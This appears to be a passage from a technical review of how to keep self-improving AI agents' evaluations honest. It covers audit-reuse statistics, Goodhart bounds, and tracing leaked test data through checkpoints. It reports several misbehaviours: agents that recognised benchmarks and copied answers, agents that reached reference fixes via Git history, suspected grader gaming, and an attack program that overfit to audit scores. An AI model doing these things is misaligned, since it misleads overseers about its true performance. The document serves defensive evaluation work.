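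| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

SEAL beat the unprotected loop for all six models, and revealing the gate's scores never helped. The size of each difference is uncertain because results varied greatly between runs. For example, Doubao averaged 35.1 under SEAL, with a half-range of 26.0. In three other games, SEAL did better in nine of 12 comparisons, tied in two and did slightly worse in one.

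It is less clear how much of the benefit came from the hidden test. In a pilot that gave every method the same number of proposals, the average final score across four models was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with SEAL. A gate that used the agent's own tests but also restored the incumbent after a rejection reached 13.9, so most of the gain in that pilot came from not overwriting good programs.

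SEAL gives no bound on the number of harmful changes it accepts. Its tolerance also allows gradual decline, because it compares each candidate with the latest incumbent. If the tolerated loss were 5%, ten such losses would reduce the score by about 40%. Lonkar's fixed reference version would prevent this.

### Why a gate's score is not a final audit

A gate keeps versions that score well on its own tasks, so its scores for those versions tend to be too high. It may also measure something slightly different from performance in use. In one of the Breakout runs, SEAL accepted a change that raised the gate's score from 12.7 to 14.2, while performance in the separate evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then rejected all 19 later candidates, which prevented further losses, but a team that saw only the gate's score would have reported an improvement.

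Guo and colleagues could detect the fall because they kept a second measure, which they call deployment truth. For each final program, they averaged the score over six complete games on each of five hidden random seeds. The gate used different hidden games. The deployment score never influenced a decision or reached the agent, so it could serve as an independent test of the loop's result.

Without this second measure, a loop's final result is open to doubt. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a loop that repairs an agent's handling of long chat histories and accepts a repair only if accuracy on held-out questions doesn't fall. In one run, a gain of 18 points on the working questions shrank to 4 on the held-out ones, and the gate rejected many overfitted repairs. But because the gate doesn't require a gain, a useless repair whose score is equally likely to rise or fall passes at least half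 the time. In one of five data splits, the loop accepted too many repairs and gained only 1 point overall. It gained 5 to 10 points in the other four, but on questions the gate had used, so these gains need a fresh test. Nakajima suggests a stricter threshold and a rule for stopping when progress levels off.

REUSE is a partial exception, because its lower bounds account for selection. If both assumptions hold, a team can report these bounds as evidence about the kind of task it sampled. The final version's raw score on the reused set is not corrected for selection.

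### PACE: stopping early without raising the error rate

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, addresses the problem of repeatedly checking a test and stopping at a favorable moment. PACE (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation) compares a candidate with the incumbent one task at a time, and the evidence works like the stake in a betting game. The stake $E$ starts at 1 and changes whenever the versions disagree:

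$$E \leftarrow E \times \begin{cases} 1+\lambda & \text{if the candidate wins} \\ 1-\lambda & \text{if the incumbent wins} \end{cases}$$

ZayxShawn sets $\lambda = 0.5$, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. PACE accepts the candidate as soon as $E \ge 1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha = 0.05$. Eight straight wins are enough, while a candidate with one loss needs ten wins. If the tasks run out first, PACE rejects the candidate.

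If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the game is fair or unfavorable to the bettor. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. This limit holds however often someone checks the stake and whenever they stop, which makes the test "anytime-valid".

The size of the bet affects how small a gain the audit can detect. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the stake tends to shrink unless the candidate wins at least 63% of the disagreements. If two versions disagree on 20% of tasks, that is a gain of about 5 percentage points, and adding tasks won't help a candidate with a smaller gain. A bet of 0.2 lowers the requirement to 55%, or a gain of about 2 points, but evidence builds up more slowly.

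ZayxShawn tested PACE on small language models that revised their own prompts, reusing 40 tasks to decide which changes to accept and checking those decisions on 120 separate tasks. In one setup, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement. A rule that accepted any change with a higher score also accepted other changes, and 30% to 42% of the changes it accepted brought no gain. PACE made only the correct change in all five runs of each model. It used about 18% fewer evaluations, but an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks made equally good decisions.

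In a second setup, no large improvement was available and the agents answered with some randomness. The simple rule made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false, and the weakest agent lost 4.9 points. PACE made at most one change over three runs of each agent. When the true gain was smaller, PACE missed some of it, capturing 14 of the 18 points available. These gains are much larger than the 3 points that matter to the coding agent's team.

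PACE limits the chance of a false success for each candidate, but not across the whole run. Testing 20 useless candidates could still give a 64% chance of at least one false success, as with the 20 checkpoints tested one by one on A. The proof also requires each disagreement to be a fair bet given the earlier ones, and that condition can fail if the loop built the candidate from results on the same tasks. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't cover the whole loop and relies on experiments there.

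Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, tries to control the whole run by giving the $k$-th test a shrinking share of a total error budget $\delta_0$:

$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta_0}{Z\,k\,\log^2(k+1)}$$

The constant $Z$ keeps the sum of all the shares within the budget. The gate then computes a lower bound on the candidate's gain and subtracts a penalty for the change in outcomes the new version causes. If the evidence is too weak, the gate keeps the incumbent.

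Sengupta says it is unproven whether the error limit holds when the agent proposes its own changes. The live coding experiments don't settle this, because Sengupta left this gate out of them to save time. Dividing a budget across tests accounts for how many tests are run, but unlike REUSE, it doesn't count the possible decision histories.

### The sealed-audit theorem

In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) ask how far a loop's reported progress can exceed its real progress. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems optimize for it. Compression progress rewards an agent when its model of the world gets better at predicting what it encounters.

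Suppose the reward in each step is the fall in the agent's loss on a fixed audit distribution. If $L_t$ is the loss after step $t$, adding up the rewards cancels every intermediate value:

$$(L_0 - L_1) + (L_1 - L_2) + \dots + (L_{T-1} - L_T) = L_0 - L_T$$

Over $T$ steps, the agent's total reward therefore equals the improvement from its first version to its last, regardless of the versions in between.

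A real audit has a finite number of tasks, so each measured loss contains some error. Let $\Delta$ be the largest such error for any version that the loop could reach. Since only the first and last versions remain in the sum, measured progress can exceed true progress by at most $2\Delta$, no matter how many rounds the loop runs. Mittal and Gupta checked the core of the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

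The bound's usefulness depends on how small $\Delta$ is. For a finite number of possible versions, Mittal and Gupta bound $\Delta$ with the same formula that Bertran and colleagues use, but they count versions instead of messages and multiply by the range of the loss. For 20 checkpoints fixed before anyone drew the 400 tasks in A, this again gives 9.1 points, so progress could be overstated by up to 18 points. With a million possible versions, it could be overstated by up to 30 points. A coding agent that can rewrite its tools freely has far more possible versions, so the bound soon becomes useless. The number of rounds doesn't appear in the formula, but longer runs can make more versions reachable.

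Mittal and Gupta identified several ways to lose the guarantee and tested each one. They measured progress by the fall in prediction loss, not by percentage points of accuracy.

- Ignoring losses: a loop can get worse, recover and collect a reward for each recovery. In a test of such cycles, the reward without losses reached 1.42, although the true change was −0.07. The coding agent's team would make the same mistake if it added up the rises between checkpoints and left out the drops.
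- Scoring the agent on data it selects for itself: this overstated progress by a factor of about 40.
- Letting a flexible model train on the audit tasks: with 24 tasks, measured progress was 2.39, while fresh tasks showed a loss of 1.50.
- Releasing too much feedback from a reused audit: a program that saw only overall scores could still overfit to the tasks.

Mittal and Gupta gave an attacking program 8,000 queries to an audit of 200 tasks. They compared five ways of releasing the scores, with 20 runs of each. They counted an attack as successful if it overstated progress by more than the $2\Delta$ limit, which was 1.64 in this experiment.

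| What the attacker received | Average overstatement | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Every exact score | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
| Scores on a fresh random subset of the tasks each time | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| Scores released by the Ladder | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| Rounded scores | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| One score only | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

Fresh subsets prevented success only by this definition, since an overstatement of 1.37 is still large. The zeros for the other defenses are encouraging, but they come from one simple attack and don't show how much useful feedback an honest loop would still get. The attack always succeeded on audits of 800 tasks or fewer and never on audits of 3,200 or more, so a larger audit also helped.

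### Choosing a method

| Method | Feedback to the loop | Guarantee | Cost in tasks | What voids or weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable holdout | Training averages, or noisy hidden averages | Answers stay close to the truth | One hidden set, larger for a bigger budget of informative answers | Direct access to the hidden data, or answers beyond the budget |
| Ladder | A rounded score after a clear improvement | The best published score stays close to the truth | One hidden set, larger for finer steps | Any other release of scores |
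| REUSE | Which candidate won, if any | All promotions in the run are real gains, with a chosen probability | One set, but thousands of tasks for small gains | Any other feedback, related tasks treated as independent, or a starting system that has seen the tasks |
| SEAL | Accept or reject | None, though it blocked large losses in tests | A small fixed set, with both versions scored in every round | Revealed scores, or gate tasks unlike real use |
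| PACE | Accept or reject | A limited chance of error for each candidate | Few tasks for large gains, many for small ones | Candidates built from earlier results on the same tasks |
| Sengupta's gate | Accept, reject or no decision | A limit for the run, unproven for self-proposed changes | A batch of paired trials for each change, with stricter tests over time | An underestimate of how much a change affects later data |
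| Signed progress on a sealed audit | Change in score, released under a defense | Overstatement of at most $2\Delta$ | Grows with the logarithm of the number of reachable versions | Ignored losses, self-selected data, memorized tasks |

If tasks are scarce and the loop has to make many decisions, reuse can be more efficient than a series of small fresh partitions. Suppose a team has 2,000 independent tasks for five decisions, each about one candidate that disagrees with the incumbent on 20% of tasks. With five fresh partitions of 400 tasks, each tested at the 1% level, a candidate would need a measured gain of about 5.2 points. With REUSE on all 2,000 tasks, it would need about 2.5 points for the first decision and at most 4.3 for the fifth. But a leak into the reused set undermines all the later tests, instead of only the one test that a leaked fresh partition would spoil.

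A fresh partition is the better choice for a single claim about a finished system. The team doesn't have to correct for every possible history of promotion decisions, so the same 400 tasks can detect a much smaller gain. It also doesn't have to show that only promotion decisions reached the loop during a long run, which is hard to prove if engineers could read the gate's logs.

A fresh partition is also better if the gate's results have suggested a new claim, or if the team wants to use the agent on kinds of task that the gate doesn't include, because none of these guarantees covers either case.

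The coding agent's team could combine the two approaches by running a repeated-query gate on the selection partition, where it makes many decisions, and opening A only once. If it used A as the gate instead, a candidate in round 10 might need a 14-point gain to pass, and the team would have to use B for its final test.

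## Detecting a breach and tracing what it touched

A team that suspects a breach has to find out when it could have begun and which checkpoints it could have affected. No published source gives a procedure for this, so the steps below are inferred from how several research groups investigated their own data in 2026. They are ordered so that no step destroys evidence that a later one needs.

1. Stop all audit queries and pause the loop. Nobody reruns A to see whether a score looks inflated, because each new result reveals more about A. To cut off access at once, the team can suspend the agent's account, which leaves the folder permissions as they were.
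2. Preserve the records. The team copies logs, transcripts, memory files, caches and checkpoints to storage that the agent can't write to, and only then repairs anything.
3. Date the first possible exposure. This is when the route opened, which may be well before the first recorded read. If nobody can date it, the window starts at the last check that found the route closed.
4. List everyone and everything that had access, including backup services and search indexes.
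5. Trace every descendant through code, weights, memories, copied tools and decisions.
6. Write down what the team can't establish, including which logs never existed.

For step 4, *Where Grounding Accuracy Lives on the IoU Curve* (2026) recommends a ledger with five fields: who had access, for what purpose, to which part of the data, whether the labels were available, and whether the access influenced a decision. The recommendation comes from a mistake in the paper's own work, which led it to withdraw its claim of a "test firewall" because diagnostics on the full test set had influenced later choices.

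Five kinds of evidence can help, and each has blind spots.

| Evidence | What a positive finding shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| File and network logs | An account opened a file or reached an address | Programs that nobody logged, and conversations |
| Planted marker strings | Marked text reached the agent or its training data | Paraphrases, and copies without the marker |
| Access probes | A route is open now | Earlier access, and routes nobody tried |
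| Duplicate searches | Two items share content | The same content in another form |
| Scores on exposed and fresh tasks | The agent gained more on the exposed tasks | Leaked knowledge that also helps on the fresh tasks |

### Logs and transcripts

Logs are usually the best place to start because they can show when an access happened and which account made it. They also reveal problems that can't be seen in the scores. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes web-browsing agents that came across the benchmark's dataset in a public repository, noted that it was a test for AI systems, and copied the answers.

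*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) reports a similar problem in a comparison of its self-developing coding agent with Codex on SWE-bench Pro. Both agents had reached reference solutions through web search or Git history. The researchers removed every task on which either agent had done so, leaving 655 tasks, on which the agents' success rates were 58.2% and 59.4%. Removing tasks can repair a comparison between two frozen agents, but not a later checkpoint that has already learned from those tasks.

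Reviewers also need to record how serious each access was. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses a scale that runs from minor violations, such as an unintended web search, through access that wasn't enough to pass the task, to access that produced the pass. In a self-improvement loop, the middle grade matters too, because a file that wasn't enough to pass one task may still influence the next checkpoint.

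Few teams can read every transcript. Hamin and Edelman's post describes a search of past evaluations. NIST reports that language models in that search scored each transcript against a list of the benchmark's known cheating risks, with an "other" category for anything unexpected. People then checked every case of successful cheating reported in the post. NIST also warns that spot checks may miss rare behavior. If one of 20 transcripts contains a breach, a reviewer who reads five at random has a 75% chance of missing it.

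Automated checks also miss things. Kadu and colleagues tested their checking tools on corrupted records of test runs designed by an outside AI agent. Simple log checks caught four of the 39 corrupted records and the full pipeline caught 25, but the pipeline also rejected three of 16 valid records. The researchers dispute some of the expected verdicts, and the records contained altered evidence rather than audit leaks. Still, a clean result from a log scanner is weak evidence that no breach occurred until someone has tested the scanner on known breaches.

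### The RSI-Opt access review

*RSI-Opt* shows how much a thorough log review can reveal. In its loop, agents called meta-agents improve another agent, which adjusts the optimizer while a neural network trains. The meta-agents rewrite that agent's policy, which consists of its instructions, notes and code library. They produced 20 new policies over five generations.

The software recorded every tool call. The researchers searched these records for file paths outside each agent's own workspace, ignoring the Python environment.

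| Agents | Transcripts | Tool calls | Flagged calls | Reads of held-out material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents adjusting an optimizer | 528 | 18,895 | 1 | 0 |
| Meta-agents rewriting the policy | 20 | 949 | 12 | 1 |

The researchers inspected the 12 flagged meta-agent calls by hand. In the first generation, before the project restricted file access, two meta-agents had read example files from a related project. One file described a task the study didn't use. The other described a task the study had designated as held out, which was image classification with deliberately wrong labels. The remaining calls listed folders that showed nothing useful, or searched for image data and timed out.

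The researchers barred the exposed policy and its one descendant from becoming parents of new policies or the final policy. This dealt with direct inheritance, but meta-agents could also read scores and change notes from other branches of the archive, so information about the held-out task could have reached a policy with no exposed ancestor.

*RSI-Opt* reports no evidence that this happened, but ideas did spread between branches through the archive summaries. One meta-agent's proposal for a training task appeared in other branches after their meta-agents had read the summaries. Sixteen of the 20 policies came after the first generation. Only one of those was the excluded descendant, so if the exposed policy's notes stayed visible, up to 15 others could have drawn on them. To settle the question, the researchers would need a record of what the archive contained at each point and who read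 it. The change notes can't replace that record, because nine of the 20 meta-agents, including the one that wrote the final policy, reached a limit on time or calls before writing theirs.

The logs can also miss files opened by the optimizer code that the agents write. This code runs inside the training process and might open a file without making a tool call.

The meta-agent read the description of one held-out task, but not test data. A cautious reader can exclude that task. On the other five held-out tasks, the final policy beats the fixed-prompt agent on four with GPT-5.5, four with GPT-6.1 and three with Opus 5.5. The evidence of transfer to the two GPT models therefore doesn't depend on the exposed task, although indirect exposure hasn't been ruled out.

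### The SkillsBench records

A team can have records of a leak but be unable to tell which results it affected. SkillsBench compares coding agents' runs with and without skills to test whether the skills help. Its maintainers reviewed 2,333 trials. They flagged 58 for abnormal skill loading or for skills leaking into no-skill runs, and seven for suspected score gaming or grader leakage.

In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) tried to match the flagged trials to the 7,554 public runs they were reanalyzing. They note that not all of the seven suspected cases were confirmed as grader access. Of the flagged records, 33 involved two models that were absent from their data, and none of the others matched. Because mismatched identifiers don't prove that the trials were different, Zhang and Long reported no contamination rate for their sample. They were right, since dividing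 65 flags by 2,333 trials would give the rate for a different set of runs. The maintainers could have prevented the problem by giving each run a permanent identifier and keeping it in every export.

The maintainers also extracted the opening prompts of 190 runs that used OpenHands, a program for running coding agents. In four of the six no-skill runs, the prompt listed 48 built-in skills. A log of the files an agent opened might not reveal this, because OpenHands put the list in the prompt. These leaks passed between two conditions of an experiment rather than from an audit into a loop, but they show why a team should save the exact prompts as well as the file log.

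### Markers, probes and duplicate searches

A planted marker is an unusual string attached to test material so that copies are easy to recognize. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, attaches a 28-character marker to every item in its private set. Its detector looks for exact copies and for strings within about four character edits. It raised no false alarms on 528 clean strings, whose highest similarity score was 0.308, below the threshold of 0.85.

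Finding the marker shows that marked text entered the model's training data or prompt, but not that the model memorized any answers. Not finding it is weaker evidence, because a paraphrase of the marked text wouldn't contain the string. The paper calls the marker "a tripwire, not a contamination test". The same string appears in the benchmark's public repository, so a hit may not come from the private set. The coding agent's team could avoid this by giving A and B separate markers and publishing neither.

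Teams can also plant marks in an agent to recognize its descendants, but a self-improvement loop may rewrite them. In *What Survives Self-Evolution*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put marked agents through programs that rewrite prompts and code. One published mark survived in none of 12 copies and another in five of 12. Their own mark, a secret ordering among equally good entries in a table the agent uses, was detected in 62 of 76 copies. Survival depended heavily on which model did the rewriting. With the same program, they detected the mark in 34 of 35 copies rewritten by Qwen3.6 and in none of six rewritten by gpt-oss-120b. A checkpoint with no detectable mark may therefore still have an exposed ancestor. Recording each checkpoint's parents when the loop saves it is safer.

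An access probe is a deliberate attempt to open A from the agent's account. Kadu and colleagues use such probes to test whether their agents can reach the evaluator's files. When they certify new tests, they treat a check that fails to run as an error and block the test from use. A probe that times out should likewise never count as a pass. Regular probes also help date a breach found later, because a probe blocked at checkpoint 6, for example, narrows the period in which the breach could have happened.

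A duplicate search can miss real copies or flag false ones. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examined more than a million programs that researchers convert into images for malware detection. Every program had a different file hash, yet 13.3% of the images had a pixel-identical copy. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) found that a looser matching method for brain scans flagged 93% of a control set with no measured duplicates. In the same study, reading the image data in the wrong orientation produced zero matches, which could have been mistaken for proof that nothing had leaked. The team should test a search on known duplicates and known non-duplicates before trusting it.

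A model may also reproduce a test item it has never seen. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) counts an item as leaked, under its main rule, only if a model reproduces the question, its accompanying material and the answer. But the WinoGrande benchmark consists of sentence pairs that differ by one word, so a match there may not come from exposure. Each of the four models in the study reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of its test set, including two with almost no matches on other benchmarks. Short bug fixes can also match without exposure, since two programmers can easily write the same line.

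### Comparing exposed tasks with fresh ones

If the logs are incomplete, a team may try to detect a leak by checking whether the agent scores higher on exposed tasks than on fresh equivalents. Opoku and Banahene (2026) tested this idea in *CleanScore* by deliberately contaminating models. Their audit compares a model's accuracy on published questions with its accuracy on rewrites that keep the same facts and answers.

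They trained each of four small language models on the published wording of 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and kept another 100 as controls. They did not train the models on the rewrites. They measured how much accuracy changed on the leaked questions compared with the controls. The table also includes a test on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Contaminated models | Gain on the leaked wording | Gain on the rewrites | Gap visible to the audit |
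|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, GSM8K | 25 points | 19 points | 6 points |
| StableLM alone, GSM8K | 18 points | 21 points | −3 points |
| StableLM, ARC | 49 points | 51 points | −2 points |

On GSM8K, about 76% (95% interval 50% to 113%) of the leak's effect carried over to the rewrites, where the audit couldn't detect it. On ARC, the audit completely missed a 49-point leak. The rewrites changed the question but kept the answer options word for word, so a memorized answer worked on both versions. When Opoku and Banahene reworded the options too, leaking a question still raised accuracy by about 20 points on average over four training runs. The same training without leaked questions produced differences of at most 2 points, so the training procedure alone doesn't explain these gains.

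An earlier attempt to plant a leak on ARC failed because the training examples ended with the letter of the right answer, while the scoring program compared the text of the options. Accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 22 points relative to the controls. A team that plants a leak to test its detector should first check that the leak has raised the score.

These were small models trained heavily on a few questions, so the percentages may not apply to a coding agent with a fixed underlying model. The main difficulty still applies, because a checkpoint that has learned how to fix a bug can use that fix however someone words the bug report. Rewriting the tasks in A could therefore hide a leak.

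New tasks from other repositories make a better comparison. If $c$ is the suspect checkpoint, $0$ the starting version, $A$ a success rate on the exposed tasks and $F$ one on the fresh tasks, the team can estimate the extra gain on A as

$$(A_c - A_0) - (F_c - F_0)$$

Subtracting the starting version's scores adjusts for a difference in difficulty between the two sets. But the 95% interval is still about ±7 points if each set has 400 tasks, the two versions get different results on a fifth of them, and the design effect is 1.3. The test would therefore usually miss a 3-point leak. Using B as the fresh set would also use up the reserve on a diagnosis.

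Comparing an agent's results on the tasks it opened with those on the tasks it didn't takes less work but is less reliable, because exposure to some tasks can also improve results on others. In a separate experiment, Opoku and Banahene trained two smaller models on half of a question bank, and both improved across the whole bank. The difference between exposed and unexposed questions was only 1.8 points in one model and −0.5 in the other.

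### Why matching hashes and scores don't show independence

If the hash of A still matches the published one, nobody has changed the file. This doesn't clear a team under suspicion, because people can read or copy a file without changing it. Different hashes also don't show that two items are unrelated. *LENS-GRF* (2026), a study of acne photographs, notes that files with different hashes may be crops of one image or show the same patient.

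Reproducing the score doesn't rule out a breach either. If checkpoint 14 contains a fix copied from A, it will probably solve the same task every time. When Opoku and Banahene repeated one of their experiments, two of the results matched to four decimal places, and they concluded only that their software was deterministic.

A second scoring program gives somewhat better evidence, because it can expose errors in the first. But Kadu and colleagues point out that their two programs came from the same team and read the same archive. If the archive is wrong or incomplete, both programs can produce the same wrong answer.

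### Who has to prove what

When logs are missing, the team that wants to call a result confirmatory should have to show that the audit was isolated, because it chose which logs to keep and outsiders can't recreate them. Otherwise, a team could protect its results by recording nothing. Trusting a contaminated result is also a more serious mistake than doubting a clean one, since it can lead the team to adopt a worse system rather than just run another test.

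Nobody can prove that no information leaked, because no log records everything an engineer remembers. Requiring that proof would disqualify every audit. The team should instead have to prove that access controls were working, that the log covers the relevant period, and that someone has accounted for every known route for a leak. A short gap in one log needn't matter if other records show that the agent's account had no access at the time.

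A missing log is a reason not to call a result "confirmatory", but it doesn't show that the score is inflated, let alone that somebody cheated. Either claim needs its own evidence. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) separates three questions that people often treat as one: whether solutions were available for training, whether the agent could reach them during the test, and whether the test software put them in the prompt. Its review of public leaderboards found many ways for contamination to occur but fewer confirmed cases.

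This division of the burden is an argument rather than an established rule, but it fits the practice of Kadu and colleagues, who leave a finding unresolved when the archive can't support it.

### Tracing the breach at checkpoint 7

Suppose the loop saves checkpoint 6 at 13:50. At 14:10 a storage update makes the folder that holds A readable from the agent's account. At 15:25, while building checkpoint 7, the agent opens 30 of the 400 task files. Another update removes that access before work on checkpoint 8 begins. Nobody notices until the auditor reviews the access log after the run. By then the team has already chosen checkpoint 14 and received its score on A.

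The earliest possible exposure was at 14:10, so checkpoints 1 to 6 predate it. If the storage system hadn't recorded when the update happened, the team would have to start the exposure window at its last successful probe. If that probe came before the run, all 20 checkpoints would fall inside the window.

The list of those with access includes the agent's account, the backup service and the agent's search tool, which had indexed the folder. The team confirms that the loop deleted the index before round 8 and that only the auditor can read the backups. The team then reconstructs the checkpoints' family tree from the parent recorded for each one.

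| Checkpoints | Ancestry | Route from A |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Saved before 14:10 | None |
| 7 | Built from 6 | Opened 30 task files |
| 8, 11, 14, 15, 19 | Descend from 7 | Inherited its code and memory |
| 13, 18 | Descend from 6 by another branch | 13 copied a search tool from 11, and 18 was built from 13 |
| 9, 10, 12, 16, 17, 20 | Descend from 6 by that same branch | None found, but the records are incomplete |

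The team searches the code and finds a special rule in checkpoint 7 for a configuration format that occurs in only one repository in A. The rule is still in checkpoint 14. The team now has evidence of a leak as well as a breach, but it can't tell how many of checkpoint 14's 248 successes depended on what checkpoint 7 had read.

Checkpoint 13 would look uncontaminated if the team traced only its recorded parents. A code comparison reveals the copied search tool because its code is identical to that of the tool in checkpoint 11. If the loop had rewritten the tool after copying it, the comparison might not have revealed the connection.

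The last six checkpoints are the hardest to judge because the agent that proposes the next version reads a shared notes file before each round, and the loop overwrites that file without keeping copies. The current notes contain no text from A, but an earlier version may have included a lesson from checkpoint 7. *RSI-Opt* left the same gap.

Leaked information could also have reached checkpoint 9 through the loop's decisions. The loop built checkpoint 9 from checkpoint 6 after comparing the selection scores of 6 and 7, and the files from A may have affected the score of 7. A single choice between two parents carries very little information, so this leak alone would probably do little damage. The missing notes could have carried much more, so the team lists all six checkpoints as unresolved.

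## Retiring exposed partitions and reclassifying results

Once a team knows which checkpoints a breach may have reached, it has to decide what the exposed partition can still test and how to label the scores already obtained from it. Retiring a partition means no longer accepting its scores as confirmation for the claims and lineages it may have influenced. Reclassifying a result means changing its label, usually from confirmatory to exploratory.

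A team can retire a partition without reclassifying earlier results. If frozen checkpoint 14's score on partition A influences checkpoint 21, the team has to retire A for checkpoint 21 but doesn't have to reclassify checkpoint 14's result.

Lonkar requires a new sample when a candidate is modified after an audit, but this rule covers only the simplest case. Nobody has published a standard for the other cases, so the rules below combine the practice of several 2026 projects with inference from the statistics.

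### How far retirement reaches

In *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes building software that recognizes songs in live concert recordings. Once someone opens a test recording in this project, it stays opened for good, but only for the claim, candidate and lineage that its result influenced. If Meiklejohn uses a 2024 show to tune the recognizer's thresholds, that show can never be used to confirm the recognizer or any descendant that inherits the tuning, even if someone starts a new code branch, deletes the result or asks another agent to rerun the test. The same recording can still be used in an unrelated study, such as one on crowd noise, as long as that study inherits no choices from the opened result.

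Retirement also covers files computed from the exposed data. A threshold picked from a sweep that includes test results carries information about the test, and so does a list of candidates ranked by test performance. After two of Meiklejohn's analyses failed, the project removed 1,120 derived files: 325 track summaries, 320 sliding-window variants, 271 other feature files, 153 variants of features for jams (improvised passages) and 51 arrays of harmonic data.

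Meiklejohn points out that the figure of 1,120 files needs care because the two analyses failed for different reasons. The first had a leak. It compared pairs of performances, and although no pair appeared in both training and test data, a single performance could appear in a training pair and a test pair. The second had no leak, but its measurement was invalid because its rule for detecting jams would have counted several minutes of composed music as improvisation. The surviving records don't show which files came from which analysis, so the total shows how much material can descend from two faulty analyses, but not how far the leak spread.

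One of the project's integrity checks passed despite the leak. It compared a value in a manifest with one recomputed from a cached baseline, and the two matched because both came from the same contaminated computation. A coding agent's team could make the same mistake by checking a suspect score against a cache that the suspect checkpoint had filled. When the team retires A, it should also trace the search indexes, memory entries, thresholds and ranked lists that came from A, and keep them out of any lineage it still wants to test on A.

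*RSI-Env* (2026), an environment for recursive self-improvement, puts part of this duty on the agent. It instructs the agent to record any accidental exposure to protected material and to exclude that material from training and update decisions. This instruction is useful but weak protection by itself, because the agent has to report its own breach and may be unable to ignore something it has just read.

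### A strict rule or a scoped rule

Under a strict rule, any exposure retires the whole partition for everyone. The rule is easy to apply, and it prevents a team from arguing that its favorite candidate escaped the leak. It also covers routes that nobody recorded, such as a conversation between engineers or a notes file that the loop has overwritten.

Retiring a whole partition is a serious loss when tasks are scarce. In the coding agent's protocol, A contains 400 of the 2,000 tasks in the cleaned pool. If one agent opens a few files, a second team loses those tasks too under a strict rule, even if it froze its own agent a month earlier and the breach can't have influenced that agent. The prospect of losing so many tasks may also discourage people from reporting small breaches.

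Meiklejohn's scoped rule avoids this waste because A stays available to the second team. But the rule relies on somebody to trace the influence, and that person may want a particular answer and may miss indirect routes such as the shared archive in *RSI-Opt*.

Meiklejohn treats the data as opened in uncertain cases. With that default, the scoped rule is the better choice for most teams. A partition stays available only for a candidate shown to be independent of the exposure, and the auditor or someone else with no stake in the score should make that decision.

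The two rules have nearly the same effect once the tasks are public. Anyone can then train on them, and a team that uses an outside company's model often can't find out what that model was trained on. It makes sense to retire published tasks for every system built after the publication date, unless its makers can show that they kept the tasks out of its training data. Agents frozen before that date are unaffected.

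### Dropping the exposed tasks or the whole partition

A less drastic option is to remove only the tasks that leaked and keep the rest. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* shows how this can change what a test measures. The study tested whether language models are better at naming the file that needs fixing on SWE-bench Verified than on ordinary bug reports from the same repositories, matching 199 benchmark issues with 199 ordinary ones. An issue counted as leaked if its text revealed the path or name of a file that the correct fix had changed.

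Such leaks occurred in 63 of the benchmark issues and 57 of the ordinary ones. The researchers removed a pair if either issue leaked, which kept the comparison fair but eliminated 98 of the 199 pairs. They later dropped one more because both issues described the same bug. The pairs that passed the leak screen differed from those that failed it.

| | 101 pairs kept | 98 pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
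| Average length of the benchmark issue | 172 words | 328 words |
| Average number of files changed | 3.48 | 2.92 |
| Share from the Sphinx repository | 21.8% | 8.2% |
| Share from the scikit-learn repository | 5.9% | 19.4% |

Long reports are more likely to mention a file, so the screen removed them more often. A model's accuracy on the surviving pairs therefore doesn't estimate its accuracy on all 199. The surviving pairs have shorter issues but fixes that touch more files, so they aren't simply easier or harder. The researchers say their estimates describe only the shorter-issue group. They also note their search found only exact matches, so some of the remaining issues may still hint at the answer in other words.

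Removing tasks has a second problem in a self-improvement loop. In the bug-report study, the leak was in the question, so removing the question removed the leak. But if later versions of an agent inherit what it read, the candidate still has the information after the tasks are removed. Opoku and Banahene's experiments suggest that this information may also help on the remaining tasks.

Removing the exposed tasks is reasonable when the exposure could not have changed the candidate, such as when a frozen agent looks up a published fix during the audit and can't save it. Even then, the team should drop the same tasks for both versions, choose them from the access log rather than the results, and describe how they differ from the rest. If the exposure came before the freeze, the team should retire the whole partition for that lineage.

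A team may also have to remove more tasks than the log lists. In the invented case, the agent opened 30 of the 400 tasks in A, which come from 40 repositories. Reading one task can reveal how its repository works, so a careful team would remove every task from that repository. The 30 tasks could come from as few as three repositories, leaving 370 tasks, or as many as 30, leaving 100. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval for a score near 60% would be about ±11 points, compared with ±5.5 for all 400.

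### What retired tasks are still good for

A team can use retired tasks for almost anything except confirmation. Meiklejohn uses opened recordings for training, debugging, regression tests (which check that old faults haven't returned) and examples in a user interface. The coding agent's team could move A into the development partition, where the loop may use every failure. The team could also use A for selection, or to test its leak detectors, since it knows which tasks the agent read.

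Moving A into development doesn't compromise B here, because the protocol keeps each repository in one partition. A team that assigned tasks to partitions individually would have to check for overlap between A and B before moving A.

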